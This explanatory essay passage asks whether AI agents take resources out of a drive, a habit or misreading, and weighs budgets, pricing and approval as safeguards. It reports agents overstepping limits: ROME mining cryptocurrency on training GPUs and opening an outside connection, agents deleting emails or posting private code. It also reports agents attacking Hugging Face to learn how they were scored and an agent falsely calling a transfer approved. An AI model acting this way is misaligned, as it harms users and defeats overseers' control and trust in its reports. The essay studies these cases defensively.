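An agent that takes too much may have a drive to acquire resources, in Omohundro's sense. It may also have picked up a habit in training, misread the task, or made an error. These explanations lead to different predictions. A drive should weaken when the resource stops being useful, while a habit may persist. Clearer instructions should reduce misreadings. An error need not benefit the agent, and shouldn't recur in a pattern that serves its goal.

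Thorstad gives the example of an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When it was later surrounded by keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. This looks like a habit, because an agent that wanted keys only for opening chests would have used them.

The shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* look more like a drive, since they became rarer when they stopped being useful. But they also became more common when the rules were vague, so the agents probably took some of them because they misread the rules. The agents were trying to finish their assigned tasks, and nothing suggests that they were trying to get credits for any later purpose. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against users' intentions.

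An incident during the training of ROME, an open-source agent model, is harder to classify. *Let It Flow* (2025), by ROME's developers, confirms that GPUs meant for training were diverted to mining cryptocurrency. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the developers first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside attacker. They then found that the traffic coincided with episodes when the model was calling tools and running code. No prompt asked for mining, and the tasks didn't require it. The model had also opened a connection from a server to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the network's protections.

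The developers describe these events as instrumental side effects of reinforcement learning. Mining is a way of acquiring money, but they don't say what the model could have used the money for, or whether mining raised its reward. Without evidence of a use for the money or a higher reward, it is too early to call this a drive. Training might have reinforced the behaviour by accident, or the model might have reproduced something from its training data. The harm was real but limited. Mining took computing power away from training, raised costs and exposed the developers to legal risk. The firewall detected the traffic, but the violations recurred across several runs.

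Agents may also seek information about how people evaluate them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly motivated by understanding how an automated test scored them. They seem to have sought this knowledge to get a better score, though training on scored tasks could also have made them attend to the scorer out of habit. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The answer would help to show whether the agents acted out of habit or worked out a strategy for the task.

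An agent can also destroy data without gaining anything. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a woman who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes some messages. The deleted messages are only promotions, so she loses nothing important. The agent appears to have misread a request for advice as permission to act, and a drive to acquire resources would not explain what it did.

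In a test based on a documented case, a user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and allowed it to consult a forum. The agent posted a reply from the user's account that included sensitive code. It found the right fix, but the user could no longer be sure the code would stay private. Here too, the agent seems to have misread permission to consult a forum as permission to post there.

### Budgets, prices and approval

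The simplest safeguard is a fixed budget. If the station's designer limits storage to 100 terabytes, the agent takes the right amount even though it bears only half the cost. The limit needn't be exact. The net gain to everyone would be about 61 points with a limit of 50 terabytes and about 55 with a limit of 200, compared with 67 at best and 0 without a limit.

A fixed budget can't adjust when needs change. Suppose a flood doubles the value of storage while its cost stays the same. The best amount is now 400 terabytes, for a net gain of 268 points, but a station limited to 100 terabytes gains only 201 points.

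A budget that is too small may also lead the agent to get around it. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took by far the most shortcuts when they couldn't finish the task by the official procedure. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues therefore gave the two Gemini models an accepted way to report that they were stuck, using the three tasks with the most shortcuts. This reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18. Reminding the models to report problems, or stating the specific rule in the prompt, reduced them by the same amount. The samples were small, and Gemini Pro improved much more than Gemini Flash. Even so, a designer who sets a budget should tell the agent that reporting a shortfall is an acceptable result.

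Charging the agent the full cost means no one has to decide how much it should take. At 0.67 points per terabyte, it takes 100 terabytes in normal times and 400 during the flood, without anyone changing the rules. If the price were 20% too low, it would take about 156 terabytes in normal times, but everyone together would lose only about 4 points compared with the best amount.

Charging an agent for the resources it takes works only if the charge reduces what the agent is trying to maximise, and if the agent can't get the resources without paying. Billing ROME's developers for GPU time wouldn't have discouraged the model from mining, because the developers would have paid. The charge would have had to lower the model's reward in training. Some harms are also hard to price, such as the loss of privacy when an agent reads a manager's mailbox. As with penalties for side effects, an agent that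 values a resource enough will accept the charge and take the resource anyway. If the money goes to the agent's operator, the people who needed the resource are no better off.

Approval is more suitable when nobody can set a reasonable price or limit in advance. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that consulted the user before completing the task exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the others. Consulting may not have caused the difference, since more cautious agents may also be more likely to ask.

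A rule that an agent must ask first works only if the agent follows it, and ROME didn't ask before it used the GPUs for mining. The system itself has to block the action until somebody approves it. *Permitted but Unauthorized* tested a similar check, which blocked actions outside an agent's assignment, on agents competing on shared systems. The check prevented most of the harm when the assigned task was winnable, but an agent could still disadvantage another by misreporting the state of its own task.

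The people who approve requests need records that the agent can't edit. In one run of *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as approved by the finance department. A reviewer who read only the agent's summary would have seen nothing wrong.

Approval also takes people's time. Suppose reviewing a request takes 1 point's worth of the station director's time. Going from 100 to 120 terabytes lowers the net gain to everyone by only 0.6 points, so that purchase isn't worth reviewing. Going to 400 would lower it by 67 points. The station could let the agent buy up to 120 terabytes freely and require approval for anything more.

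| Case | Fixed budget | Charging the full cost | Approval beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station takes 400 TB | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it if the reviewer counts the offices' losses |
| ROME mines cryptocurrency | Doesn't prevent it if the GPUs are already within the budget | Might prevent it if the charge lowers the reward | Prevents it if the system can recognise and block mining |
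| Agent moves another team's credits | May encourage it | Might prevent it if the agent bears the other team's loss | Prevents it if the transfer tool requires approval |
| Agent reads unneeded records | Limits how many it reads | Requires a price for privacy | Prevents it, but with many interruptions |
| Agent deletes emails | Doesn't prevent it | Might prevent it if the charge covers possible losses | Prevents it |

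An agent could check its own plan for records it doesn't need before anyone else has to. *OverAct* tested a method in which the agent reviews the access it intends to use and removes what it doesn't need. Most of the benefit came from the explicit removal step, and asking the agent to justify its choices was less effective. Such a check would do little against an agent that wanted the extra data for another purpose. Cao and colleagues also found fewer violations when agents used software that separates planning from acting, but the agents then completed far fewer tasks within their limits. Counting only violations would have made this software look like an improvement.

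If the cause is a habit from training, limiting what an agent can do may contain the habit without removing it. After the mining incident, ROME's developers collected examples of unsafe behaviour and built tasks with hidden hazards, such as a coding task in which changing protected system files looks like a quick solution. They then produced safe solutions for further training. This might correct the habits that the examples cover, but it would be unwise to rely on it for hazards nobody thought to include.

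Fourie (2025), in *Instrumental goals in advanced AI systems*, argues that people should concentrate on understanding instrumental goals, managing them and directing them towards human ends, rather than trying to eliminate them. Fourie says conventional alignment research treats these goals as sources of risk and tries to limit tendencies such as resource acquisition and self-preservation. Drawing on Aristotle's account of what things are, Fourie argues that an artefact's form and material can have effects its designers didn't intend, and that in an advanced AI system these may include instrumental goals. Such goals would then follow from what the system is and wouldn't be accidental malfunctions.

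In the storage example, a designer who removed the station's tendency to acquire storage would lose the 67 points that the first 100 terabytes bring. A budget or a price keeps that benefit and prevents excess acquisition, so both are ways of managing an instrumental goal.

Fourie's argument fits the test results less well. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each, so capable agents don't inevitably break rules to get resources, at least on seven short tasks. Longer tasks or more capable systems might give different results. The argument also doesn't settle which behaviour people should manage and which they should forbid. The station's designer would want to regulate how many drives the agent buys, but ROME's developers had no reason to allow any mining.
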